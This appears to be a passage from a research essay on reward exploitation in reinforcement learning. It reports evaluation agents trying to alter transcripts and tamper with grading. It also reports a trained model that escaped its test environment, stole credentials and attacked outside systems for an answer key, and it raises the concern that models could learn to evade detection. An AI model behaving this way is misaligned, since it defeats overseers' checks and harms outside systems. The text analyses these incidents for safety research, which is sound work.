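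The investigators concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. Within hours of starting the board, the agents could generate the flags. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and expected the scorer to check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags. They therefore looked for ways to replace the target software, alter the transcripts or tamper with the grading. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check, so a forged flag alone would have passed.

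Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, because the vulnerability they were told to use didn't let anyone in. METR says the agents that started looking for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained at least one disguised command, though all the disguises it saw were small in scale. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse them. OpenAI's planned fixes were outside the investigation's scope, so it offers no evidence about what would prevent a repeat.

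The GPT-5.6 Sol tests and the ExploitGym incident were evaluations, and neither shows that training taught the behaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether training could teach it. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a model of the same class as the company's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulations based on the recent incidents, the trained model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The same model without this training never made an unauthorised attack.

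The model misbehaved when doing so could raise its score. In evaluations with no clear grader, or where misbehaviour wouldn't have helped its score, it appeared aligned, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research. They say it is very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations that anything is wrong with the model. They tentatively conclude that exploitation in training is a plausible contributor to the real incidents. That caution seems right, because the experiment shows a possible cause but doesn't link it to any particular incident.

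Wu and Tang summarize an earlier Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), as showing that reward exploitation can lead to broader misalignment.

Qi and colleagues say that the industry has no general solution. They recommend attacking training environments to find their flaws, monitoring transcripts during training, and inoculation prompting, which elicits the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it afterwards.

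### What the records leave out

These cases don't show how common exploitation is across RLVR training. Wu and Tang deliberately gave their models access to the tests, Qi and colleagues picked environments with known flaws, and Zhao and colleagues began their study because a run had failed. The 99.9% rate for Phi-4-mini shows how far an exploit can spread once it is available, but not how many training runs leave one available. The figures can't be averaged because some are shares of all problems, some are shares of accepted answers and one is a share of transcripts.

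The records also include only exploits that someone noticed. Each left a sign outside the reward, such as GPT-4o's lower grades, suddenly short answers, an overwritten test or written reasoning about the scorer. An exploit that produced correct-looking work of normal length would be much harder to find. After incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a hacking task with no permitted solution.

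A fall in recorded cases wouldn't necessarily mean that models were exploiting rewards less. METR finds Sol's overt cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed worse behaviour. If future models showed much less overt cheating, METR might become more concerned, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes, among other analyses, examining whether a developer's training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

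The cause of even a well-documented case may be unknown. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to examine whether they can trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs. A full inquiry could take weeks or months.

### Whether a proposer would make exploitation more likely

Wu and Tang's models turned to exploitation when honest reward was scarce, and the ExploitGym agents usually did so when their tasks were impossible. A proposer trained to write hard tasks tends to create both conditions, which is a good reason to think it may encourage exploitation. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes Absolute Zero's proposer reward, which favours tasks that the solver rarely gets right, as a common choice. On a fixed set of problems, the solver earns honest reward more often as it improves, but this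 proposer keeps making that reward scarce again by writing harder tasks.

As with the planted errors, this reward doesn't distinguish between tasks the solver occasionally solves and tasks on which an exploit occasionally works. Once the exploit always works, the reward favors tasks where it doesn't yet work reliably or where a different one is needed. The proposer and solver could together exploit a verifier's weaknesses one after another, much as successive attackers found new ways to beat KataGo.

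An exploit that worked on every task would be easy to see in the training log, because the proposer's reward would fall to zero and stay there. A sound proof checker would prevent many of these exploits. Wilf and colleagues call formal verification a "non-exploitable" training signal, but this applies only to the solver's proofs, not to the proposer's specifications.

Nobody appears to have measured whether a proposer raises the rate of exploitation. Wu and Tang's set-up would suit this test, because an overwritten test function is easy to recognise. Two identical solvers could train with the same access to the tests, one on a fixed set of problems and the other on tasks from a learning proposer. Comparing how often each solver overwrote the tests would show the proposer's overall effect. A third run, on human-written problems that the solver solves about as often as the proposer's tasks,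 would help show how much of that effect came from harder tasks.
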